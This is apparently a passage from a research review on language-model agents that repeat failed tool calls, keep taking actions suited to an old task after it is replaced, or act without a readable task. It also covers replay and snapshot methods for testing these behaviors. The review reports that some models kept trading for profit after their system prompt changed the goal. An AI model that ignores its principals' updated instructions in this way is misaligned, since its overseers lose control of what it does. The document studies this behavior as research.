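The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The description, which names the tool and the type of error but leaves out the call itself, removed 76% of the effect across all six models. The bare notice worked at least as well, so the benefit must come mainly from omitting the call's wording.

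For these two models, the standard record had raised the log probability of a repeat by 18.9, so the bare notice returned it roughly to its level before the failure. None of the changes pushed it clearly below that level. In program repair, however, the description made the failed program less likely than it had been before the failure.

Gumaan links the weak effect of the instruction to research on prohibitions that name the forbidden thing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), for example, found that when a model used a word it had been told to avoid, naming the word had raised its probability in just over a quarter of cases. But Gumaan told the model not to repeat "a call that has already failed" and named no particular call, so this explanation may not apply.

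### The remedies in a running agent

Gumaan restored the loop to test whether the remedies work when an agent makes its own mistakes. Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 office tasks under each condition, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. One new remedy, a ban, blocked the last token of a failed call whenever the model had repeated the call up to that token.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Episodes ending in a loop |
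|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description instead of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Ban on failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The ban clearly reduced repetition, by 23 percentage points. Repetition fell by about 14 points with the description, but that could be chance. Neither raised the number of tasks solved, partly because 18% of this model's actions were ordinary prose where the scaffold expected a tool call.

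Only the instruction improved success, and the evidence for that is weak because the gain was just four tasks. The published interval suggests that no task succeeded without the instruction but failed with it. If so, a sign test gives $p = 0.125$.

Less repetition doesn't always mean the agent has changed its approach. In one task, the agent tried to save a converted distance, but its call contained an invalid expression. Under the standard record, it wrote the same call five times. Under the ban, it wrote the call once and then kept adding pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. These altered calls count as new actions rather than repeats, but the agent never corrected the invalid expression.

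Deleting the failed attempt produced the most repetition, mostly because greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same context. Once the scaffold removes all trace of a failure, the agent must make the same call again. If it first fails on step two of six, it fails five times, and four of those failures (80%) are repeats. The 33% of tasks solved and the 67% ending in a loop add up to 100%, as we would expect if the agent could never get past a failure.

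This result points in the opposite direction from the single-call scores. The agent repeated its own mistakes much less when the failed call stayed in the context than when it was removed.

### Do clean restarts help or hurt?

Gumaan's result seems to conflict with Yang's conclusion that clean restarts always raise success. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Liufu and colleagues that fresh attempts had a small advantage in models not trained on their failures. Yang's conclusion rests on an assumption, so the more important comparison is between Gumaan's experiment and the one by Liufu and colleagues.

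Two more experiments are relevant. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, gave a model up to five retries at each of 252 failed programs for a simulated robot arm. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, gave GPT-5.4 mini one retry in each of several conditions after 181 failed attempts to fix Python bugs. The table includes both, along with Gumaan's study of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Liufu and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-4B before further training:

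| Model | Temperature | Outcome | Failure in context | Clean context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0 (greedy) | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | 31% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0 (greedy) | Task solved | 42% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.6 | Bug fixed on second attempt | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.7 | Robot task solved within five retries | 21.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | Bug fixed on one retry | 39% | 30% |

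Much of the conflict disappears when repetition and task success are considered separately. Gumaan's strong result concerns repetition. The difference in success was only two tasks out of 24, which is too small to contradict other findings.

Decoding probably explains most of the rest. At temperatures of 0.6 and above, a model can produce a different attempt each time it starts from the same clean context, which it can't do under greedy decoding. Other work supports this explanation. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) found more repetition at the lower temperature in 21 of 24 comparisons, using agents built on diffusion language models. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, chose a temperature of 0.8 partly to avoid the loops that occur at zero. At 0.8, Qwen3-8B's average score over eight environments was 54.4 with its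 full history and 68.9 with most of the history regularly cleared.

The experiments also differ in how much of an attempt they restart. Gumaan deleted one failed step and let the agent continue from the same point. The others restarted the whole attempt. In the bug-fixing studies, an attempt contains many calls, and a small change early on can lead to a different patch.

Model size may matter too, but the studies can't show how much, because the only model below 4 billion parameters was also the only one run with greedy decoding. A better test would run one model with greedy and sampled decoding, with and without the failure in context, and record repetition and success.

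When Aphale and Singh showed the model its failed program, they also told it to edit that program, so the instruction may explain the low success rate of 21.4%. When they hid the program and gave the model short advice selected by the type of failure, success rose to 85.3%. Advice selected for a different type of failure did just as well, at 86.1%, so the model seems to have benefited from general guidance about the task rather than a diagnosis of its mistake. On one lifting task at a temperature of 0.2, clean attempts beat attempts with advice by 19.6 points, so clean restarts aren't always a bad choice at a low temperature.

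In the study by Ye and colleagues, the advantage of seeing the failure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Fewer retries ended without any change to a Python file when the model saw a record of its failure. This outcome is closer to a measure of persistence than success is, but they chose it after seeing the data. A notice that the previous attempt had failed, with no other information, made no significant difference.

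### Larger models

Within each model family that Gumaan tested, the larger model had a smaller gain. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero gain at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan argues against relying on this figure. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, far beyond the largest model tested.

No one has reported the corrective gain for frontier models, but Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, ran a related test on five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. They inserted a prescribed failing call into a task, returned one of several error messages, and let the agent make up to eight more calls. When the fault was in the call itself, such as a missing argument, the agents recovered in about 79% to 99% of trials whatever the message said, even if it was just "Operation failed."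 The failed call was in the context every time, so these models evidently didn't get stuck copying it. The study measured recovery rather than the next action, so they may still have repeated the call once or twice before correcting it.

The message mattered much more when the agent had hit a rate limit and only needed to make the same call again. When the message said "Wait before retrying.", these models recovered in 6% of trials and nearly always ended their turn. When it named the call to repeat, they recovered in 88%.

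### What a single call leaves out

An agent that is likely to repeat a failed call isn't necessarily stuck, because it may be checking whether the failure was temporary. In Gumaan's study, repeating a failed call would never work, but it was usually the correct response to the random timeouts that Toh and colleagues introduced.

An action can also matter mainly through what it leads to. Suppose a download fails and the agent lists the files in a folder. That call neither repeats nor replaces the download, but it may reveal a cached copy that the agent uses two calls later. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that a step with almost no direct effect can have a large total effect by changing what the agent chooses at a later step.

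In principle, researchers could recover such plans by scoring every call in every context the agent might reach, since a stateless model carries information between calls only through its context. In practice, there are too many contexts to score. Four possible actions at each of six steps produce $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences for one task, and a real agent has far more than four options.

Models that reason before acting add another difficulty. The probability of an action $a$ in context $x$ is then an average over every piece of reasoning $r$ that the model might write first:

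$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

Researchers can estimate this by sampling the reasoning many times, but scoring only the action leaves the reasoning out. The reconstructed history may also lack the model's earlier reasoning. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) reduces this problem by putting the model's own reasoning into the history wherever its action matches the prescribed one. If the model departs from the prescribed path, the history reverts to the reference version.

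The corrective gain measures repetition of one action, not willingness to continue. Researchers could use the same method to test willingness to continue more directly, by scoring the simulated office's command for ending the task in Gumaan's experiment before and after a recorded failure. If the command became more probable, that would suggest that the failure made the model more inclined to stop, though only at that call.

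## Removing or replacing the goal while keeping the history

If an agent is acting toward its stated goal, changing the goal should change what the agent does, even when the rest of its context still fits the old goal. Suppose an agent has tried twice to download a data file, and an experimenter then rewrites the task so that it no longer requires the file. An agent that was retrying to complete the task should stop. If it tries a third time, the retry must come from something else, such as the pattern in its history or a habit from training.

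To run this test, researchers split the context into the stated goal $g$ and everything else, $c$, which includes the history, the latest observation and the available actions. They then compare the probability of the same action under two goals:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid g, c) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_\theta(a \mid g', c)$$

Removing or replacing the goal leaves the weights and the rest of the context unchanged, so any difference in behavior is due to the goal. Researchers have mostly run this test on agents that were making normal progress, so applying the results to retries after a failure is an inference.

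### The test in animal psychology

Psychologists use the same reasoning to separate purposeful actions from habits. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early experiment in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, and tested the animals without the reward. Moderately trained animals pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the reward, but animals with far more training kept pressing.

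Persistence after a change of goal isn't evidence of habit if the subject hasn't understood the change. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) studied 107 students who learned over one or three days to press keys for money. One of the outcomes then began to cost them money. The length of training made no difference, but students were more likely to keep pressing if they had misunderstood the instructions about the change. An observer who saw only the key presses could have mistaken that misunderstanding for habit.

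### Acting on an unreadable task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 decision points from recorded episodes in the text-based simulations ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" and kept the history, the current observation and the available actions. They left out the agent's earlier reasoning because it could have given the task away. Five models each responded ten times at each point, for 20,000 responses in total, and could either act or ask the user a question.

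All five models sometimes acted without a readable task. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were as follows:

| Environment | Acted, all decision points | Acted, next step suggested by context | Acted, choice still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues sorted the decision points by what had just happened and set aside unclear cases. If the agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the context suggests opening the safe. The context doesn't show where the phone should go if the agent has picked it up but not yet moved.

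Models acted more often when the context suggested a next step in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and environment, and equally often in the remaining one. The gap was sometimes small. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B acted in 99.5% of responses when the context suggested a step and 95.4% when it didn't. The two groups also contain different decision points, so they may differ in other ways. WebShop was the only environment where the researchers fixed the groups before generating responses, and GPT-5.6-Sol's gap was smallest there.

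### Whether acting without a task is a mistake

Acting may be a sensible default when an agent can't read its task. Some actions, such as looking around a room, are useful for almost any goal. The history may also reveal the goal. Liu and colleagues used a program to check that no full copy of the task remained, and excluded WebShop histories with visible search queries, which often repeat what the customer wants. But they left in the objects, completed steps and selected options, which are good evidence of what the task was.

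Qwen3.5-Plus used this evidence in one response. An earlier step had selected grey curtains. The model noted that nobody had stated the goal, reasoned that the user must want grey ("otherwise why click it?") and bought them. The inference was reasonable because the agent that made the earlier choice knew the task. Such inferences could also explain why models act more often when the context suggests a next step, since the history probably reveals more about the goal at those points.

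To find out whether the actions were safe guesses, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether each one depended on the missing details. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times. In 920 of those cases it acknowledged that the requirements were missing, and the judge rated all 920 actions as dependent on those requirements. However, the judge was told not to treat the agent's earlier choices as confirmation of what the user wanted, so the ratings can't show whether the history is good evidence of the goal.

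A further experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to measuring how much an agent's performance suffers when it doesn't ask for clarification. They ran whole episodes with damaged task descriptions, such as "kettle shelf" for an instruction to put a kettle on a shelf. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol never asked for clarification, yet it completed 90.0% of the damaged tasks, compared with 94.7% of the intact ones. In ScienceWorld, where the damage removed details such as which box to use for which result, its success fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It failed 62 damaged ScienceWorld tasks that it had completed in their intact form, and in 59 of them it never asked about the task. Going ahead without asking was therefore reasonable in ALFWorld but often led to failure in ScienceWorld.

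### Giving the agent a different task

Replacing the task addresses both explanations more directly than masking it does. The agent has a readable task, so it doesn't need a default. The history may still point to the old goal, but that goal now conflicts with an explicit instruction.

At each decision point, Liu and colleagues chose a new task for which the next action in the original recording, the source action, was wrong. For instance, if the recorded agent went on to choose blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. They then measured source-action persistence:

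$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{responses that match the source action}}{\text{all sampled responses}}$$

They used 458 pairs of old and new tasks, with five responses to each new task. The measure covers a single action and involves no setback, despite having "persistence" in its name. The agent hasn't yet carried out the source action, so the history usually contains no record of it to copy, whereas the history in Gumaan's experiment included the failed calls.

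A model might keep the old action because the new task is impossible from that point. To rule this out, the researchers replayed the recorded history in the simulator and confirmed that some sequence of actions would complete the new task. They also excluded steps that suited both tasks. In WebShop, the old and new tasks differed in exactly one option, such as color. The old sequence of actions had to earn the full reward under the old task and less under the new one, and correcting that option had to restore the full reward. In ScienceWorld, the replayed world had to contain the same objects and allow the same actions as the original, and every temperature had to be within 0.1°C of its original value.

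These checks leave some ambiguity. A model could take the history as evidence that the user still wants the old outcome, or misunderstand the new task. Choosing the old action also doesn't always mean abandoning the new goal, because the agent may be able to undo the mistake later.

### Source-action persistence during training

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on recorded episodes, separately for each environment, and measured source-action persistence along the way. Averaged over the seven models, their results were as follows:

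| Fine-tuning steps | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 7.3% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| 800 | 29.3% | 13.8% | 14.8% |

The share rose between the start and step 800 in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The largest rise was for Ministral-8B in ALFWorld, from 6.0% to 55.0%. The exception was Qwen3-4B in WebShop, where the share fell from 10.0% to 8.6%.

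Part of the early increase may come from the models learning the answer format, since a response the scoring program can't read counts as a non-match. That is less of a problem after step 20, when the models have had some practice with it, and the share still rose from step 20 to step 800 in the same 20 combinations.

The rise in source-action persistence doesn't by itself establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that training made the models less sensitive to their tasks, because fine-tuning also makes the source action more likely under its original task. Suppose a model chose that action 20% of the time under the original task and 2% under the new one before training, and 90% and 14% after. Source-action persistence would have risen sevenfold, but the gap between the two tasks would have grown from 18 to 76 percentage points, so the task would affect the choice more than before. Researchers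 need the rates under both tasks to tell whether sensitivity fell. The same design can supply them, because it also includes five responses to each original task.

Attention provides some separate evidence. When the models processed the same responses at every stage, their attention to the words of the task fell overall and their attention to the current observation rose. But attention is an indirect measure, since later parts of the context can also carry information about the task.

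Reinforcement learning also raised source-action persistence in the one model tested, Qwen3-4B. Over 200 updates, persistence rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. Fine-tuning had slightly lowered it for the same model in WebShop. This contrast may not be reliable, because the published error bars cover variation between test cases but not between training runs.

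The models may have persisted because they missed the new task. To make this less likely, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action. Source-action persistence still rose between steps 20 and 800. In one response, the model correctly restated its new task, to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

A low score doesn't show that a model has adopted the new goal either. After training on all three environments together, Qwen3-8B kept the source action in 7.2% of ALFWorld responses but chose the next step that the researchers had verified for the new task in only 13.3%. A task often has several good next steps, so some of the other responses may have been sensible.

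As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a training penalty that applies when replacing the task with a similar one raises the model's prediction error on a recorded response by a smaller factor than it did before training. With Qwen3-8B, the penalty reduced source-action persistence and raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

### Why training might have this effect

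In recorded training episodes, the history nearly always fits the task. A model can therefore predict the next action either by checking the task or by continuing the pattern in the history, and ordinary fine-tuning rewards both equally. The same problem affects robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. In *LangForce* (2026), the scene alone was almost enough to determine what to do. A robot model that received no instructions in training or testing succeeded on 44.6% of tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them.

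Robot models may carry on with the old task when the instruction changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that models told to pick up butter still picked up the alphabet soup from the original task. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model given a meaningless string of letters instead of an instruction made nearly the same movements as before.

The way researchers remove the goal can also affect the result. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that two newer robot models responded strongly to an empty instruction but relatively little to one that named an object not in the scene. The strong response may have occurred because the unusual input disrupted the models, so an experiment that used only empty instructions could overstate how closely they follow instructions.

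### Reversing the goal of a running agent

The tests by Liu and colleagues examine one response at a time. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) changed the goal partway through an episode and let the agent continue. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit. After 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing carbon emissions. They kept the agent's history and did not add a message announcing the change.

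Over the next ten steps, the OpenAI models and Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept buying for profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. In one transcript, it wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and then decided to sell its high-emission stocks.

Qwen3-235B's failure to switch doesn't seem to come from a general disregard for system prompts. In a separate test with no earlier trading, where the system prompt and the user gave opposite goals, it was among the models most likely to follow the system prompt. The history is a plausible cause, but after the goal changed, the simulation also began sending the agent messages that argued for profit. Starting a new episode with the emissions goal and the same messages would separate the effect of the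 messages from that of the history.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, investigated which feature of a history keeps an agent on an old goal, using models that are now several generations old. They instructed the agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the less completely the agents returned. When the researchers replaced that phase with one token repeated to the same length, most of the effect disappeared, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause.

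Arike and colleagues then filled the phase with examples of the agent replying with random strings, and performance worsened as the examples accumulated. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents match the pattern of their earlier responses. It is weaker evidence about old goals, because an agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools and gets the worst possible score without pursuing any goal.

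### Whether behavior can settle which goal a system has

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It mainly criticizes a method that attributes a goal to a system to the extent that pursuing the goal would predict the system's behavior. Its example is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than another for finding cheese, so random wandering is as consistent as any other behavior with the theory that the mouse wants cheese.

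Adding cheese still doesn't show which goal the mouse has. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all or relief from hunger, and it would make the same run in each case. We can always describe a goal in finer detail, and we generally can't tell from the behavior which description is right.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system solves this, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is limited evidence against other ways of looking inside. Arghal and colleagues, for example, recovered the approximate location of their maze agent's goal from its internal activations. This shows that the agent represented the location, but not that it was trying to reach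 it.

Observing an agent in one fixed environment can't reveal its true reward function, but experimenters can learn more by changing the environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that if the experimenter can freely change how actions affect the environment, a small number of experiments recovers the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. Arghal and colleagues point out that such results assume an agent that maximizes its reward perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, which language-model agents are unlikely to do.

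Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that past behavior may not be enough to predict what even an ideal agent will do. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how each treatment affects patients. Two internal models of the disease fit everything it has done, but they lead to opposite treatment choices when a second drug holds a patient's blood pressure fixed. In other cases, observers can rule out some of the agent's actions without knowing which internal model it has.

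Replacing the task also rules out some explanations, but it doesn't identify a single goal. If an agent chooses blue when the task asks for blue and red when it asks for red, it isn't just continuing the pattern in its history. It might be buying what the user needs, following the latest instruction or clicking whichever color the task names. Describing the color without naming it would test the last explanation, but others would remain.

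The objection therefore weakens the claim that an agent has one particular goal much more than the claim that an action depends on the stated task. Researchers can check for that dependence without choosing between descriptions of the goal. For example, if an agent is equally likely to click blue whichever color the task requests, the requested color isn't affecting the click, whatever goal the agent may have. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions.

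## Restoring a saved episode and checking that it was restored

Suppose an agent's download has failed three times and the agent is about to try again. To test whether a reminder earlier in its context is responsible, researchers can restore a saved state from that moment (a stored copy of the episode's environment and running processes), remove the reminder and let the agent continue. This method is called counterfactual replay. Because the agent might have stopped after the next failure anyway, researchers also need a control, called a placebo continuation, in which they restore the same saved state and change nothing relevant.

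### What a saved state has to contain

A restored episode can differ from the original in several places:

- **Files and services.** These include the code the agent has edited, the packages it has installed, and any databases or online accounts it has changed.
- **Running processes.** An open Python session holds variables in memory, and a server may be waiting for requests.
- **Random number streams.** A simulator may use random numbers to decide which tool calls fail, so the position in the stream determines the next failure.
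- **The history and the scaffold's own records.** These include the conversation and the number of calls that remain.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers have to restore files and processes together. The coding scaffolds SWE-agent and OpenHands reset an agent's files with Git, a version-control tool, which leaves running processes as they were. If an agent downloads a data file and loads it into a Python session, and researchers then use Git to return to a point before the download, the file disappears but the session still holds the data. The agent may therefore not need to download the file again.

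Saved files alone are enough to restore an environment under strict conditions. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that frees memory by shutting down idle agent environments and rebuilding them later. It requires that each action run as a new process that ends before the shutdown, that the history be stored outside the environment, and that anything later actions need be in designated folders. If an agent still needs a server it started, the system leaves the environment running.

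### Snapshots and re-execution

An experimenter can return to an earlier moment by loading a snapshot, a copy made at the time. Dong and colleagues made frequent snapshots practical by storing only what had changed since the previous one. In their software-repair tasks, a typical step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. Their system, DeltaBox, freezes the current layer of files and writes later changes to a new layer, so going back only requires switching layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts new processes from it. Restoring a state took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for two systems that copy a whole virtual machine.

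The other way is to start again from the initial state and repeat the recorded actions. This works only if the actions have the same effects each time. In the same tests it took 14.2 seconds on average. About half of that was spent on the actions, and most of the rest on restarting the agent and reloading its indexes.

A third method, a variant of re-execution, repeats the program's steps but supplies the recorded results. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that restarts a system of several cooperating agents and intercepts each request to a model or tool. The software returns the recorded result if the request matches the record and stops the replay if it doesn't. From a chosen step onward, everything runs live.

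This method avoids asking the model to make the same choices again, but returning a recorded result doesn't repeat the action's effect. The restored agent may read that it saved a file when no such file exists. Luan and colleagues therefore guarantee the replay only if the outside world has been reset, isolated or restored and the program's own steps are deterministic. *Chronicle* (2026), a similar tool for testing agents, has the same limitation when a recorded step depends on something outside the record, such as a clock or a database.

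Recordings also lack results for any new action the agent takes. In *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, Mudasiru (2026) replayed recorded runs with the network cut off and reproduced them perfectly in all 250 attempts. Such replay is useful for debugging but can't show what the agent would have done after a change. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends either a frozen copy of the environment or a set rule for answering requests that aren't in the record.

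### Exact and distributional replay

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes two standards for a restored episode. In exact replay, a restored run with the same actions and random draws matches the original bit for bit. In distributional replay, individual runs may differ, but many continuations of the restored episode produce the same mix of outcomes as continuations of the original.

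Let $Y$ be the outcome, $h$ the original history, $h'$ the changed one, and $u$ all the random draws after the restored moment. The effect in one particular episode and the average effect are

$$Y(h', u) - Y(h, u) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_u[Y(h', u)] - \mathbb{E}_u[Y(h, u)]$$

Researchers need exact replay to claim that, without the reminder, this agent would have stopped after its third failure, because that claim concerns one episode. Distributional replay is enough to claim that removing the reminder makes an agent in this state more likely to stop, but researchers must run several continuations with the reminder and several without it.

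Using the same random draws in both arms can also make an average more precise. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, who use replay to train question-answering agents, give the standard formula, in which $Y'$ is the outcome after the change:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y' - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y') + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y', Y)$$

For instance, if a chance series of tool failures makes the agent give up in both arms, the covariance is positive and the effect of the failures partly cancels when the arms are compared. The benefit may be small in practice. Meng and colleagues' trained agents fully answered 36.8% of one set of questions when the arms shared their draws and 36.7% when they didn't. One likely difficulty is that the draws stop matching as soon as one arm makes an extra tool call.

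### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. They used AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which tool calls can fail at random, and wrote their own software for saving and restoring states. They replaced the language model with a fixed script that had the correct answers and retried failed calls, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

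With random failures switched off, every state they tried passed their check. They then set the failure rate to 5% or 20% and tested 24 states at each rate. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, and each restored process started with the same seed as the live run:

| Comparison | States that differed, 5% failures | States that differed, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
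| Live run and a state rebuilt by re-execution | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a snapshot that includes the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The restored snapshots differed from the live run in 38% and 83% of states. Runs with unrelated draws would have differed in about 45% and 84%, so the snapshots reproduced the live run's tool failures hardly better than an unrelated run would.

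The snapshots had left out the position in the random number stream. If the live run has used 30 numbers when researchers save the state, its next tool call uses number 31, but a restored process with the same seed starts again at number 1. All five copies start there, so they agree with one another but differ from the live run.

When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the copies without a seed, the copies disagreed with one another in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, so comparing them would have revealed the fault. Setting a seed, normally a sensible precaution, hid the fault by making every copy wrong in the same way.

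The final grade didn't reveal the fault either. All copies and live runs got the same grade because the script retried until it succeeded. This problem would affect a study of persistence more than a study of success. A failed tool call is a setback, so a snapshot that moves the failures also changes how many retries the agent needs.

The test used one benchmark and the researchers' own snapshot software, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ran a version with one fixed seed for all states, in which 18 and 24 of the 24 states differed. They chose which version to treat as primary after seeing both results, but both support the same conclusion. Nobody has yet measured how much a fault like this changes the behavior of an agent that uses a language model.

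They found a different fault in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. Copying the saved database files back had no effect at first because the program was still using a copy in memory. The program gave no error message, and they noticed the problem only by comparing the database contents. After they cleared the copy in memory, all 25 restored states in a small test behaved identically.

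### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers report a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate reference run. For exact replay, the procedure is as follows:

1. Save a state during a live run.
2. Continue the live run with a fixed series of actions and record every result.
3. Restore the saved state and repeat the same actions with the same random draws.
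4. Compare the result of each action and the final state.
5. Repeat this for many states, count failed restorations, and compare the agreement rate with a threshold set in advance.

Researchers can check a restored episode against the live run or a run rebuilt by re-execution, but not against another copy of the snapshot. For distributional replay, they instead compare unchanged restored continuations with live ones on a specified measure, such as the number of retries, and test whether the difference is within a margin set in advance.

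A certificate covers only what the fixed actions test. If they never use the email tool, a fault in restoring the mailbox goes unnoticed. Checking the inputs isn't enough either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an earlier study that re-created 590 states by repeating recorded actions. That study verified that the recorded actions matched, but didn't check the resulting states.

The number of restorations tested also matters. If $n$ independent restorations show no mismatch, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the mismatch rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Meng and colleagues found no mismatches in 20,480 restorations on one task, so the limit is 0.015%. For 24 restorations the limit is about 12%, even if the states were a random sample.

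Meng and colleagues also proved a limit on how far such errors can distort a result. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and the distribution of restored continuations differs from the correct one by at most $\delta$ in each arm, the difference between the arms is wrong by at most $2\delta$. A mismatch rate of 0.015% could therefore shift the result by up to 0.03 percentage points, and a rate of 12% by up to 24 points. These limits assume that the check detects every relevant fault.

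A comparison without a certificate can still be valid for the restored state, because if both arms start from the same faulty copy, the difference between them is a real effect in that copy. The certificate is needed to apply the result to the original episode.

### Placebo continuations in ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a model can diagnose another agent's failure, with a placebo built into the scoring rule. The failed agent, the worker, is a small model doing office tasks for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. A second model reads the whole failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to the moment before that step by repeating the recorded actions, and confirms that every result matches the record byte for byte. It then takes the replacement action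 and lets the same worker continue alone.

If the worker originally took action $a_t$ at step $t$, and the replacement is $a'$, the score is

$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

Each $Y_j$ is 1 if the continuation completes the task and 0 if it fails. The subtracted average comes from the placebo, which reruns the worker's original action at the same step and follows it with fresh continuations. Subtracting it removes the success that the worker would have had without any diagnosis.

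In one published example, the worker had paid a customer's refunds but sent an incomplete email about them. Nine models chose to replace the email. Seven of the replacements scored +80 points because the worker succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five in the placebo. The other two scored +60, with four successes each. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund, one step earlier. That change scored −60 because none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five in the placebo at that step.

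Before scoring any diagnoses, Canale and Soulis checked which runs had a stable outcome. They returned each run to the worker's first irreversible action, such as a refund, and replayed it from there five times. They kept failed runs in which at most one continuation succeeded, and successful runs in which at least four did. Of 143 candidate runs, 103 passed, including 62 failed runs. On average, 3.5% of the continuations of those failed runs succeeded.

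That 3.5% probably underestimates how often the workers recover, because the same continuations were used to decide which runs to keep. A run with a true recovery rate of 30% would still be kept 53% of the time. The rate also depends on the step from which the run restarts. When Canale and Soulis replayed the workers' own actions at randomly chosen steps of the 62 failures, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The placebo therefore has to start from the same step as the intervention.

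Selecting stable runs also limits what the results cover. *Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failure from different points in a run. It classified 7 of 25 natural failures as unstable under replay, and 23 of 50 runs in which the experimenters had introduced mild faults. A study of persistence that excluded unstable runs might lose the cases where the agent was close to giving up and a small change could have changed the outcome.

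### How many continuations are enough

Five continuations per arm say little about a single run. If each continuation succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5}} = 0.316$$

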